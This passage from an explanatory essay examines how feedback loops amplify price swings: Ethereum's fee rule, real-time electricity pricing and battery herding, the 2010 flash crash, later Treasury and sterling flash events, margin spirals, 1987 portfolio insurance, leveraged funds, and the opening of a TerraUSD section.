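The same team then ran 720 simulations of 600 blocks each under more realistic conditions. Maximum prices ranged from 10 to 100 gwei, and demand drifted and sometimes jumped. There were still stretches in which full and empty blocks alternated. These were more frequent when demand was high or variable, but the waiting pool, where transactions sit until a block includes them, made the biggest difference. If the pool discarded every transaction whose maximum price was below the current fee, such stretches almost never occurred. If it kept transactions with maximum prices up to a third below the fee, the stretches were about as common as when it kept everything. When the fee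 falls, the waiting transactions all become eligible at once and fill the next blocks.

Real block data match part of this. In *Optimality Despite Chaos in Fee Markets*, Leonardos, Reijsbergen and colleagues (2022) report that other researchers later confirmed alternating full and empty blocks on the live network. Leonardos and colleagues themselves found that blocks were on average about 2.9% above the target under Ethereum's original system of block production, and about 2.0% above after that system changed in 2022. They also proved that the long-run average can't be below the target or more than about 6.3% above it, even if the fee is chaotic.

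The overshoot occurs because a 12.5% fall outweighs a 12.5% rise. One full block and one empty block together multiply the fee by 1.125 × 0.875 = 0.984, so equal numbers of each would keep pushing the fee down. For the fee to stay level, about 53.1% of blocks must be full and the rest empty, which makes the average block 6.3% larger than the target. An update rule that multiplied the fee by some factor for rises and divided it by the same factor for falls would hit the target on average, but would not stop the swings.

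The same arithmetic gives a rough measure of the swings. An average excess of 2.0% implies that the typical block (by root mean square) missed the target, in either direction, by a little over half the target. Uneven demand, with quiet minutes and busy ones, would produce the same excess as a fee that overshoots by itself, so the excess alone can't identify the cause.

In December 2022 the target was 15 million gas and the limit 30 million. The network has since raised the limit, but the rule uses only the ratio of block size to target, so bigger blocks alone do not change the results above. A different step or a different ratio of limit to target would change them.

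### Electricity at real-time prices

Most households pay a fixed price for electricity, while the wholesale price changes every few minutes. Many economists have argued for passing the wholesale price on to customers, so that they use less when power is scarce. Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter studied the resulting feedback loop in *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing* (2011). In their main model, the grid operator does not know how customers will react. It forecasts that demand in the next interval will equal demand in the last one, and sets the price at the cost of producing one more unit at that level. Customers adjust to the price, and their new demand becomes the next forecast.

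Suppose that a price rise of 1% cuts demand by 0.3% and would lead producers to supply 0.5% more. If the price is 10% too high, demand is 3% too low. The operator then sets the next price 6% too low, since 3/0.5 = 6, and the one after that is 3.6% too high. Each error is −0.3/0.5 = −0.6 times the previous one, so the price settles. If smart heating and car chargers double the response of demand to 0.6%, the factor becomes −1.2, and the errors grow from 10% to −12% to 14.4%. These devices make demand more flexible, as the policy intends, but they also raise the gain of the loop.

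Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter proved that the market is stable if the ratio of the two responses stays below 1 at every price. They also derived a ceiling on volatility proportional to 1/(1 − ratio), so raising the ratio from 0.5 to 0.9 makes the ceiling five times as high. Actual volatility can be far below it. In simulations of a single day with new prices every five minutes, one market was about 51 times as volatile with real-time pricing as without it, and another was 2.3 times as volatile. The cost and demand curves were illustrative, so these figures are not forecasts for any real grid.

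A ratio above 1 does not always mean instability, and one of the paper's examples has a ratio of 2 and is stable. Stability also depends heavily on the share of customers on real-time prices. If demand that responds by 0.6% makes up only a tenth of the total and the rest ignores the price, the overall response is 0.06% and the ratio in the example above falls to 0.12. The model also leaves out congested power lines, limits on generators and uncertain supply. The researchers note that responsive demand may be worth the added risk when supply is volatile, as it can be with wind and solar power.

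Batteries offer a sharper test because they respond within minutes. Several European grid operators publish the price of imbalances almost live and reward firms that depart from their schedules in the direction that helps the grid, which TenneT calls passive balancing. *Herd Behavior in Decentralized Balancing Models* (Bruninx, Decuyper and colleagues, 2026) simulates this for Belgium, where firms receive a new price every minute with a delay of about two minutes. Each simulated battery discharged at full power when the price was above one threshold, charged at full power when it was below another, and otherwise did nothing. The researchers used Belgian market data for 2023 and added more and more batteries.

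With 200 megawatts of batteries, balancing the grid cost about 12.5% less than with none. Beyond that point the cost rose, and from 450 megawatts it was higher than with no batteries. The batteries were correcting more than the whole imbalance, much as four programs did in the earlier example, so the grid operator had to buy reserves to counter them. The simulated owners still made money after the batteries had become a burden on the grid, although less per megawatt than at first, so profit alone would not have led them to stop.

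The minute-by-minute imbalance swung more as capacity grew, but the quarter-hour average hardly changed because the swings cancelled out. Firms settle their bills on the quarter-hour averages, while the grid has to balance at every moment.

A gentler price formula, which averages the prices of the reserves in use instead of following the most expensive one, gave the lowest costs from 300 megawatts upwards. Bruninx and colleagues suggest that less extreme prices cross fewer batteries' thresholds, which amounts to a lower gain. Their simplifications may matter. The simulated grid operator could not share reserves with neighbouring countries and acted once a minute, whereas the real one recalculates every four seconds. The simulated batteries responded to the price without allowing for their own effect on it, which the owner of a large battery would probably take into account.

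Field evidence concerns firms that trade on imbalance prices, not households on real-time tariffs. *Speculative Imbalance Positions by Non-Physical Traders* (2026) reviews studies that found these firms do respond to the price, so the feedback loop exists outside simulations. One study found firms exploiting price differences but no sign that this had threatened grid stability. In another case, players who exploited the rules worsened imbalances, destabilised the grid and raised costs for consumers. Research on American markets, where speculators trade on the gap between the day-ahead and real-time prices, mostly finds that this trading narrows the gap and lowers costs.

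In the Netherlands, grid operators have seen unexpected peaks in the flow between the national transmission network and local networks. *A congestion-dependent imbalance pricing mechanism for regions allowing passive balancing* (2025) lists many firms reacting at once as one of several causes. This case is the closest match to the theory, but it does not show how much of the peaks the feedback loop caused. The simple model also can't represent this problem, because it has one price for the whole grid, and a response that balances the country as a whole can still overload a particular line.

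### What the linear model leaves out

The condition on kb assumes that b, the market's response, is constant, but it rarely is. A pricing program with kb = 0.9 is well within the stable range. If buyers become two and a half times as sensitive to price, perhaps because a rival has opened next door, kb rises to 2.25 and the program diverges. Testing the program in ordinary weeks would not reveal this risk, because it measures b only under ordinary conditions.

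Many systems also react in jumps. When the imbalance on the Belgian grid is smaller than 25 megawatts in either direction, the price stays at the ordinary market level, because the operator doesn't want firms to respond to such small imbalances. Just outside that band the price can leap, and every battery whose threshold it crosses switches on at once, so the gain goes from zero to very large. The operator has proposed a formula that smooths the edge of the band, but in the simulation this did little to change the overall pattern of costs.

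The linear model also has no memory, whereas buyers often postpone a purchase instead of giving it up. Someone who delays running the dishwasher during an expensive hour still has dirty dishes in the next one. *Stability Analysis of Wholesale Electricity Markets under Dynamic Consumption Models* (2016) models customers who build up such a backlog. Prices stay stable if the marginal cost of generation is less than half the marginal discomfort from the backlog. The limit is higher, and prices settle faster, if customers also dislike departing from their normal consumption, because they then respond less abruptly. Memory has the opposite effect in Ethereum's waiting pool, where transactions left over from expensive minutes return together when the fee drops and push it up again.

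## How do fast trading algorithms turn a fall into a crash?

On a financial exchange, the market's response to a price change can shift within seconds, though the linear model treats it as fixed. As buy orders are used up or withdrawn, each further sale lowers the price more than the last.

The best-documented case is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices fell by more than 5% in under five minutes and regained most of that loss within half an hour. Much of the debate about it concerns high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade for the firm's own account many times a second and rarely hold a position for long.

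### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

The standard account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC, the US regulators for futures and for shares. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprinted an edited version of their summary. The account begins with the E-mini, a futures contract worth $50 times the S&P 500 index of large American companies, which trades electronically on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. Investors use it to bet on the whole market or to insure against a fall.

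By 2:30 p.m. New York time, worries about Greek government debt had pushed the Dow Jones share index down about 2.5%. Buy orders waiting in the E-mini's book had shrunk from nearly $6 billion early that morning to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 a mutual fund group started to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its share portfolio. It used an execution algorithm of the kind described earlier, set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume with no limit on price or time. In an earlier sale of this size, the group had combined manual trading with algorithms that also considered price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell. This time the whole order took about 20 minutes.

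High-frequency traders bought many of the first contracts and built up a holding of about 3,300. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, also bought E-minis and at the same moment sold shares or SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. This spread the selling to the stock market.

Between 2:41 and 2:44 the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce their holdings, and the E-mini fell about 3%. They then rapidly bought from and sold to one another, which the regulators' staffs compared to a game of hot potato. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 they traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all trading, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Over the same seconds the price dropped another 1.7% to a low of 1056. Fewer than 1,050 contracts of buy orders remained in the order book, less than 1% of the morning's level.

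At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers had returned, and the price began to recover. The fund group's program kept selling until about 2:51 while the price rose quickly.

Individual shares kept falling. Many firms that normally offered to buy and sell had programs that paused automatically when prices moved too far, so that staff could check what was happening. The staff wondered whether the data were wrong, whether the exchanges would later cancel trades, and whether there had been a disaster they had not heard about. Some firms then widened the gap between their buying and selling prices, some offered smaller quantities, and a significant number left the market.

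Market makers with a duty to quote prices at all times had kept placeholder orders, known as stub quotes, at absurd prices such as one cent or $100,000. When no other orders were left in the book, customers' orders traded against these. Many were stop-loss orders from small investors, which are instructions to sell once a price falls to a set level. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 values, and the exchanges later cancelled them. But over 98% of the shares traded in those 20 minutes changed hands within 10% of the 2:40 price. The Dow had been down almost 1,000 points but closed down 348.

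### How volume misled the program

The selling rule increased sales as trading volume rose, as though a busier market could absorb more. CME Group, the exchange's owner, published E-mini volume for each five-minute interval of that half-hour. The last column below shows 9% of each figure.

| Five minutes from | Contracts traded | 9% of volume, per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 2:30 | 73,880 | 1,330 |
| 2:35 | 161,723 | 2,911 |
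| 2:40 | 247,653 | 4,458 |
| 2:45 | 276,094 | 4,970 |
| 2:50 | 205,188 | 3,693 |

These rates add up to about 69,000 contracts from 2:32 to 2:51, close to the 75,000 that the program sold, so the published rule explains most of what the program did. The selling rate it allowed more than tripled in ten minutes while buyers were disappearing. At 2:45 the program was selling as many contracts about every 15 seconds as there were buy orders left in the whole book.

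The program's own sales also raised the volume to which it responded. Suppose that unrelated trading amounts to V contracts a minute, and that every contract the program sells leads to h contracts of trading in total, counting its own sale and each later resale. If the program's pace settles, it settles at:

sales per minute = 0.09 × V / (1 − 0.09 × h)

With V = 15,000, roughly the pace at 2:30, the program sells about 1,480 contracts a minute if h is 1, meaning nobody resells anything. It sells about 2,450 a minute if h is 5, and 13,500 if h is 10. If h is above about 11, sales never reach a steady pace and grow every minute until the order is complete. The value of h that day is uncertain, because bad news and falling prices would have raised volume even without the program. It could have been very high for short spells, since fast traders exchanged about 135 contracts for each one they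 kept during the seconds of hot potato trading.

A price limit or a fixed timetable would have broken this loop. With a fixed timetable, the program's pace would not have depended on how often other firms resold the same contracts.

### Small inventories and simultaneous withdrawal

Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors who were mainly reducing their positions sold over 80,000 E-minis net, while investors who were mainly adding to theirs bought about 50,000, leaving about 30,000 for others to buy. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examined whether fast traders could have bought them, using records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May. It identified accounts that bought and sold all day but ended up holding almost nothing, and classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders and the rest, about 190 on an average day, as market makers.

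The 16 accounts could absorb less selling than their trading volume made it seem. They made up about 34% of volume in the three days before the crash, but together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts in either direction, on those days or during the crash. The market makers never held more than 1,500, and the two groups combined never held more than 6,000, which the program could sell in less than a minute and a half at its pace after 2:40. Arbitrageurs were able to buy most of the 30,000 contracts because they were selling shares at the same time.

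Limits like these are sensible for the firm that sets them, because a trader who earns a fraction of a cent per dollar traded cannot afford a large holding in a falling market. The danger is that many firms reach their limits together, since they have all bought from the same sellers. When one firm stops buying, the others buy more from those sellers and reach their limits sooner.

The automatic pauses in the stock market had the same flaw. Each program stopped trading when prices crossed a threshold, as its designers intended, and one firm's withdrawal would have had little effect. On 6 May many firms withdrew within a few minutes, which moved prices further and gave the remaining firms a reason to leave. In the earlier model, each withdrawal raised the gain of every program that was still selling.

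### The dispute over the cause

The regulators' staffs concluded that the automated execution of one large order triggered the crash in a market already under stress. They did not name the seller, but according to MarketWatch, many people blamed Waddell & Reed, a Kansas fund manager. The company said it had not intentionally disrupted the markets.

WatersTechnology's *Sharing the Flash Crash Pain* reported that most attendees at a trading conference doubted that one order could explain the crash. They had some grounds for doubt. The order's 75,000 contracts were only about 7% of the E-minis traded between 2:30 and 3:00, by CME Group's count. In preliminary figures from SEC and CFTC (2010), the S&P 500 was already down 4.35% at 2:40, about half its eventual fall of 8.58%. In *Crash Cart*, a statement he made as a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010) wrote that there was no single culprit, but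 that the order had sent the market into shock.

The program sold about 35,000 contracts while the price was falling and the remaining 40,000 or so during the rebound. The market evidently had enough buyers for an order of this size at 2:50 but too few at 2:44, so the order's effect depended on the state of the order book.

How the program sold is also in dispute. Nanex, a market data firm, argued that it only posted offers and waited for buyers. Menkveld and Yueshen, who studied the order itself, found that half of the program's sell orders were limit orders, which set a minimum price, and half were market orders, which accept whatever price is available. They also argued that arbitrage between the E-mini and SPY may have broken down. If so, E-mini sellers would have lost their main route to buyers in other markets.

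Kirilenko and colleagues became more cautious as their paper developed. In a 2011 draft, they concluded that high-frequency traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse by how they responded. In the 2014 draft, they wrote that these traders had contributed by demanding immediate trades ahead of others. In the final version, published in the *Journal of Finance*, they stressed that high-frequency traders' trading pattern did not change when prices fell. Second by second, these traders tended to buy as the price rose and sell as it fell, both on calm days and during the crash. Market makers did the opposite on calm days, but their pattern changed during the crash.

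These results rule out one popular explanation, that the fast programs behaved differently on 6 May. They do not clear the programs of blame, because a rule that follows short-term price movements and keeps holdings small does little harm on a calm day but gives no support when prices plunge. The paper claims only that the traders' holdings and prices moved together, not that one caused the other. It is also not an independent check on the official account, because the regulators based part of that account on an early version of the paper, and all four authors had worked for the CFTC as staff or contractors.

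Another suspect emerged in April 2015, when US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader who worked from his parents' house in west London. They accused him of spoofing, which means giving others a false picture of supply or demand by placing orders the trader intends to cancel. According to the charges, he kept up to $200 million of E-mini sell orders in the book for more than two hours on 6 May, just above the market price, and a program moved them whenever the price approached. Other traders would have seen what looked like heavy selling and might have lowered their own bids. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in November 2016, and in January 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to time served and a year of home confinement.

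Sarao's plea established that he had spoofed the market, but not that he had caused the crash. The regulators' staffs had not listed spoofing among the causes in 2010. Kirilenko's team could not have detected it either, because their trade records contain only orders that led to a trade, and a successful spoofer's orders never do. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin later studied the full order book in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* and judged it highly unlikely that Sarao's orders could have caused the crash. He had also switched his program off minutes before the steepest fall. His orders may have helped to drive away buyers earlier in the afternoon, but that is much harder to prove.

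### US Treasuries, 15 October 2014

Four years later, the market for US government debt, the largest and most liquid of its kind, had a similar spike in the opposite direction. Between 9:33 and 9:39 a.m., the yield on the ten-year Treasury note fell from 2.02% to 1.86%, which means its price jumped. By 9:45 the yield was back at 1.99%. Its range over the whole day was 0.37 percentage points. Only three days since 1998 had seen a wider range, and there was major policy news on all three.

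Staff from the U.S. Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC jointly investigated the move (U.S. Treasury, 2015). The only notable news had come an hour earlier, when retail sales were reported to be slightly weaker than forecast. Based on past experience, a surprise of that size would have moved the yield by about 0.02 percentage points.

Trading volume again rose as liquidity fell. During the 12 minutes, volume was six to ten times its usual level, while the order book held about a fifth of the year's average quantity for that time of day. Banks widened the gap between their buying and selling prices, and for a while offered almost nothing for sale on the main electronic platforms. Principal trading firms, which trade for their own account and mostly at high speed, kept the gap narrow but cut the quantities they offered.

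As prices rose, the trading firms' share of volume in the ten-year note reached 73.5%. Some of their programs kept offering notes for sale while others bought at whatever price was available, so the group's total holdings ended almost unchanged. In the first half of the episode, most of the purchases enlarged positions that the programs already held, so the staff rejected the explanation that the buying was merely hedging by market makers who had sold too much. Two kinds of fast program were therefore trading, one supplying liquidity and the other using it up.

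The inquiry's staff could not determine what set off the spike. They found no large order, or large change in anyone's holdings, that explained it. They noticed that a surge of cancelled orders had slowed the futures exchange's computers just before the spike began, and that some firms were trading with themselves unusually often, but they could not tell whether either had contributed. Unlike the 2010 crash, the spike led to no cancelled trades, and prices moved without sudden gaps, probably in part because of fast market-making programs.

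### Sterling, 7 October 2016

The pound fell by almost 9% against the dollar in under a minute, soon after midnight in London. *The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016* (2017), by a working group at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, reconstructs the fall almost second by second. At 00:07:03 a pound was worth $1.26. The market remained orderly for the next eight seconds, as the pound fell to $1.2494 and traders exchanged about £252 million on one of the main platforms. Sellers initiated nearly all of this trading.

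At 00:07:15 a rapid price move triggered a ten-second halt in sterling futures in Chicago, and the gap between buying and selling prices in the currency market widened sharply. By 00:07:34 the pound was at $1.20 and several platforms had no buy orders left. Seven seconds later someone sold pounds at $1.1491. Within 13 minutes of the first drop, the pound had settled about 2.2% below where it started.

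The BIS attributed much of the selling to feedback loops, in which a fall in the pound led to more selling. A bank that has sold the right to sell pounds at a fixed price loses money when the pound falls. To protect itself, it sells pounds, and it has to sell more as the price drops further. Stop-loss orders have a similar effect. The halt in futures trading in Chicago may have made matters worse, because some firms use futures prices to set their own and withdrew when those prices were missing. The working group could not separate the effect of the halt from that of the price fall just before it.

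Automation was only part of the problem. Salmon (2017), the Bank of England's head of markets, said in the speech *Market Functioning* that both human and automated traders had withdrawn. It was early morning in Asia, when few people trade the pound, and the BIS noted that the staff on duty had less experience with sterling and knew less about which algorithms suited such conditions.

The working group had much weaker evidence than the American investigators. Currency trading has no single exchange and no complete record of prices. The two platforms the group studied each handle perhaps 5% to 10% of sterling trading, and the data did not identify the traders. The group could not rule out a typing error or deliberate manipulation, but found little hard evidence of either. Individual conduct was outside its remit. The Irish Times' *What caused October's sterling flash crash?* notes that the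 *Financial Times* had reported that regulators were looking at a Citi trader in Japan. Citi said that its operations had worked properly in a thin market.

### Evidence that fast trading helps

Crashes are rare, and there is good evidence that algorithms make trading cheaper on ordinary days. Cause and effect are hard to show, because algorithms may be used more for shares that are already easy to trade. In *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011) addressed this problem by studying a change at the New York Stock Exchange. In 2003 the exchange began to publish its best prices automatically, starting with a few shares and adding the rest in stages. This gave programs fresher information but made little difference to human traders, so any shift in liquidity probably came from the programs. For large companies, the gap between buying and selling prices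 narrowed, and market makers lost less money to better-informed traders. There was no clear effect for smaller companies. The researchers cautioned that share prices had been rising calmly in the period they studied, and that algorithms might be less helpful in a turbulent or falling market.

Brogaard and co-authors tested that in *High Frequency Trading and Extreme Price Movements* (2018). They took the most extreme 0.1% of ten-second price moves in a sample of shares on Nasdaq, the American exchange, in 2008 and 2009, and compared how fast traders and others behaved. On average, the fast traders bought during sharp falls and sold during sharp rises, which dampened the moves. But when several shares made extreme moves at once, the fast traders took more liquidity than they supplied. When a single share falls on its own, a fast trader can buy it cheaply and hedge with others, but when everything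 falls together there is little left to hedge with. The study is therefore least reassuring about days like 6 May 2010, when the market as a whole fell. Its data cover only Nasdaq's own exchanges, which handled about a third of trading in Nasdaq-listed shares in 2010.

Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan also studied September 2008, when US regulators temporarily banned short selling (selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price) in financial companies. They concluded that short selling by high-frequency traders harmed liquidity in those volatile weeks, because they traded against slower traders' outdated offers before those could be updated, while short selling by others improved it. Kirilenko and colleagues found signs of the same practice in the E-mini on the three calm days before the crash. Fast traders bought an unusually large share of the last contracts available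 at a given price, just before the price rose.

Studies that measure only the gap between buying and selling prices can miss how little is on offer at each price, which was the weakness that mattered in 2010 and 2014. On 15 October 2014 the fast firms kept the gap narrow but offered much less at each price. That matters far more to a fund selling 75,000 contracts than to a household buying ten shares. U.S. Treasury staff noted that the gap in Treasuries had stayed near its historical low, and they raised but did not settle the question of whether better liquidity on average might come with rare but severe breakdowns.

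## What happens when rules force everyone to sell?

In 2010 many trading firms made the crash worse by leaving the market. Some rules instead require their users to stay and sell, and to sell more the further the price falls. Examples are a lender's margin call, a pension fund's hedging formula and the daily adjustments of a fund that promises three times the market's daily return.

### The amplification formula

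Let g be the further fall, in per cent, that a 1% fall causes through the selling it triggers. Suppose g is 0.6 and bad news takes 2% off the price. The triggered sales take off another 1.2%, that drop triggers sales that take off 0.72%, the next round takes off 0.43%, and so on. For an initial shock of x, the rounds add up to:

total fall = x + gx + g²x + … = x / (1 − g)

The total fall here is 2% / 0.4 = 5%. The same shock causes a total fall of 10% if g is 0.8 and 20% if g is 0.9. If g is 1 or more, each round is at least as large as the one before, and the fall continues until the forced sellers have nothing left to sell, buyers arrive from outside the loop, or somebody halts trading.

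Leverage and liquidity together determine g. As a rough guide:

g = s × (L − 1) × m

Here s is the share of the market that leveraged investors hold, L is their leverage, and m is the percentage by which the price falls when investors sell 1% of the whole market. After a 1% fall, the trader described earlier, who started with $100 and a leverage of five, has $495 of shares and $95 of their own money. To return to a leverage of five, the trader must hold $475 of shares, so they sell $20, or 4% of the original holding. If such investors hold 5% of the market and m is 3, g is 0.05 × 4 × 3 = 0.6. If buyers then withdraw and m doubles, g rises to 1.2, even though nobody has borrowed more.

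Real investors react less smoothly because most keep some spare margin. A small fall forces no sales, but a larger one pushes many of them to their limits at once.

### Margin spirals

A fall in prices can also raise the margin that lenders require. *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity*, by Brunnermeier and Pedersen, models traders who use borrowed money to buy when other investors want to sell. Lenders set the margin to cover all but the most unlikely losses. If they can't tell whether bad news or a temporary rush of sellers caused a fall, they treat it as a sign of higher risk and ask for more margin. The traders then have to sell some of their holdings, which lowers the price and raises the margin again in a margin spiral. A loss spiral can happen at the same time, as each fall reduces the value of the traders' remaining holdings and so the money they have to support them.

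The model leads to the same formula. Suppose that the margin is $10 a share and that other investors will take 100 more shares for every dollar off the price. If the traders lose $1,000 of their own money, they must sell 100 shares, and the price falls by $1. If they already held 400 shares, they lose another $400 from that fall, so g is 0.4 and the loss spiral alone multiplies the first fall by 1.67. If instead each $1 fall raises the margin by 20 cents on 1,000 shares, it ties up another $200, so g is 0.2 and the margin spiral alone multiplies the fall by 1.25. With both at once, g is 0.6 and the multiple is 2.5, so the spirals together add 150% to the first fall, compared with 67% and 25% separately.

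Brunnermeier and Pedersen note that margins more often rise in real crises, though they do not have to. Lenders who knew that a price was only temporarily low could safely ask for less margin, since the expected recovery would protect them. They also show that the price can drop suddenly. In one example, an asset is worth 120, and the market can settle at that price or at about 94. If traders lose a sixth of their money, the market can no longer settle at 120.

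### Portfolio insurance in October 1987

A put option is the right to sell at a fixed price, which protects its owner against a fall. In the 1980s Leland O'Brien Rubinstein, a Californian firm, and its imitators sold pension funds portfolio insurance, which aimed to give similar protection without a put. A computer model told the fund to hold fewer shares as the market fell and more as it rose. stories.finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, by a former member of the official inquiry's staff, calls this selling low and buying high. The designers accepted the resulting losses because they expected them to be smaller than the price of a put. Most portfolio insurers traded index futures, which was quicker and cheaper than trading hundreds of different shares.

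The report of that inquiry, the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), is usually called the Brady report after the chairman, Nicholas Brady. It estimated that portfolio insurance covered $60 billion to $90 billion of shares, more than four times as much as at the start of the year. Under a typical model, a fund had to sell over 20% of its shares after a 10% fall in the market.

The market fell by about 10% between Wednesday 14 and Friday 16 October. The trade deficit had turned out $1.5 billion larger than expected, and members of Congress had proposed ending tax benefits for financing takeovers. The Brady report calculated that the models required sales of at least $12 billion by Friday's close, but the insurers had sold less than $4 billion. Over the weekend one adviser told a client to sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday. Other traders could guess that the insurers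 were behind on their sales, and some sold first in the hope of buying back more cheaply.

On Monday 19 October the insurers sold futures equivalent to about $4 billion of shares, and three of them also sold almost $2 billion of shares directly. As futures became cheaper than the shares they represented, arbitrageurs bought futures and sold $1.7 billion of shares, which spread the selling to New York. After about 2 p.m., delays in the New York exchange's electronic order system discouraged the arbitrageurs, and prices in the two markets diverged. The Dow lost almost 300 points in the last hour and a quarter and ended the day down 508 points, or 22.6%. The insurers still had not sold as much as the models required. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported Leland O'Brien's statement that the wild market had prevented the firm from completing its clients' futures sales.

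Mutual funds behaved much like the insurers because they have to pay customers who withdraw, a rule that can force sales without a computer model. One fund group accounted for about a quarter of the New York exchange's volume in the first half hour on Monday.

### How much did the formulas add?

The insurers' share of Monday's trading depends on the total used. Their trades, worth roughly $6 billion, were equal to about 15% of the $41 billion traded in shares and futures combined, and about 28% of the value of shares traded in New York. In the futures market alone, they made up over 40% of trading, excluding market makers.

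The Brady report concluded that portfolio insurers and other price-insensitive sellers had played a prominent role in the crash. *Final Report of the Committee of Inquiry* (Miller, Hawke and colleagues, 1988) disagreed. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the insurers sold their futures, had appointed the committee. The committee pointed out that other investors had sold three to five times as much as the insurers, and that prices had fallen as far in many countries without portfolio insurance. The exchange's staff also found no reliable relation between price changes and trading by pension funds and broker-dealers over 15-minute intervals on 19 and 20 October. CFTC (1988) staff doubted that insurance and arbitrage had driven the market down in a cascade. They thought it could explain at most a brief realignment of futures and share prices, caused by a wider change in what investors thought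 shares were worth.

The evidence from abroad is the most persuasive of these points. London was down 10% by midday, before trading in New York had begun, so a very large fall could happen without American insurers. But this does not show how far the American market would have fallen without them. The statistical test is weaker because two days contain only about 50 such intervals, so it could easily miss a real effect.

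A rough calculation shows why the dispute is hard to settle. A model that requires selling 20% of a portfolio after a 10% fall requires selling about 2% for each 1%. Across all insured shares, that is $1.2 billion to $1.8 billion, or around 0.05% of a market worth about $3.2 trillion. During the crash, about 3% of all shares changed hands while prices fell 31%, a ratio of roughly ten to one. If sales moved prices at that rate, g would have been between 0.4 and 0.6, and the loop would have roughly doubled the fall. But this treats the whole decline as an effect of trading, including any part caused by the news, and the insurers sold only part of what their models required. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out everyone who sold because they expected the insurers to sell. Miller and colleagues accepted that this fear might have mattered as much as the insurers' actual sales, but considered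 it difficult to document.

Tuesday's trading also suggests that the insurers' selling pushed prices down. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange suspended futures trading at 12:15 p.m., which cut most insurers off from the market, and the Dow rose 125 points in 45 minutes. When futures trading resumed, the insurers sold again and the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. Miller and colleagues attributed Tuesday's recovery to companies' announcements of share buybacks and the Federal Reserve's promise of support. These may explain the afternoon's rise, but not the drop right after futures trading resumed.

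Margins rose during the same week. The margin requirement for one S&P 500 futures contract went from $5,000 to $15,000 in October, according to Brunnermeier and Pedersen, and one New York bank raised its margin for some borrowers from 20% to 25%. A borrower with $100 who was already at the limit would have had to cut a $500 position to $400 even if prices had not moved. By Monday's close, 13 of the firms that made markets on the New York exchange had no buying power left. Miller and colleagues found little sign of a margin panic among futures traders, since the number of open contracts rose slightly on Monday and speculators bought more than they sold. The spiral probably did more harm to the market-making firms than to futures traders.

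### Funds that rebalance every day

Leveraged exchange-traded funds work on a similar principle but are open to anyone with a brokerage account. Such a fund promises a fixed multiple of the day's return on a share or an index. To keep the multiple constant, it has to trade every day. If A is the investors' money in the fund, L the multiple and r the day's return, then:

- the fund starts with a position of L × A
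- after the market moves, the position is worth L × A × (1 + r), and the investors' money is A × (1 + L × r)
- the position it now needs is L × A × (1 + L × r)
- the difference, which it must buy or sell, is A × L × (L − 1) × r

A $1 billion fund with leverage L = 3 holds a $3 billion position. After a 5% fall, the position is worth $2.85 billion and the investors have $850 million left. Three times that is $2.55 billion, so the fund sells $300 million.

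Some funds offer a negative multiple, so they gain when the market falls. They too sell after a fall, because L × (L − 1) is also positive when L is negative. The gain makes each fund larger, so it needs a larger bet against the market to maintain its multiple.

| Multiple L | L × (L − 1) | Trade by a $1 billion fund after a 5% fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | none |
| 2 | 2 | sells $100 million |
| 3 | 6 | sells $300 million |
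| −1 | 2 | sells $100 million |
| −2 | 6 | sells $300 million |

Investors who bet on a rise and investors who bet on a fall do not cancel each other out. A fund with a multiple of 2 sells assets worth 2% of its investors' money for each 1% fall, which is about as strong a reaction as a typical portfolio insurance model had in 1987.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) says that leveraged share funds have grown significantly in recent months, particularly those that hold AI-related shares. In the United States, these funds hold around $200 billion, mostly for small investors, compared with about $15 trillion in ordinary share funds. If the $200 billion is all investors' own money, a 5% fall in share prices would require sales of $20 billion if every fund had a multiple of 2, and $60 billion if every fund had a multiple of 3. The American market is far larger than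 in 1987, so sales of this size would matter less if they were spread across it. They are more dangerous in a few popular shares, where the funds could own a larger portion of the shares available to trade.

The Bank considers the funds small so far, but warns that their daily trades can amplify price moves, and compares current conditions with the period before the sell-off of summer 2024. Hedge funds are also borrowing more, and their balances with the banks that finance their share trading have grown by about 40% in a year, to a record. A leveraged fund sells a predictable amount each day, but a hedge fund may sell nothing until its lender asks for more margin. Because other traders can calculate a leveraged fund's sale in advance, some may buy and soften its effect, while others may sell first, as they did in 1987.

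### TerraUSD, May 2022

TerraUSD was a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency meant to stay at one dollar. Many stablecoins are backed by reserves of dollars or government debt, but TerraUSD relied mainly on a rule that let anyone swap one TerraUSD for a dollar's worth of Luna, the system's other cryptocurrency, or the reverse. The system destroyed the coins it received and created the coins it paid out.

In ordinary times the rule created a stabilising loop. If TerraUSD slipped to 98 cents, traders could buy it, swap it for a dollar's worth of Luna, sell the Luna and keep two cents. Their buying pushed TerraUSD back up. But the Luna they sold was newly created, so the cost fell on existing Luna holders.

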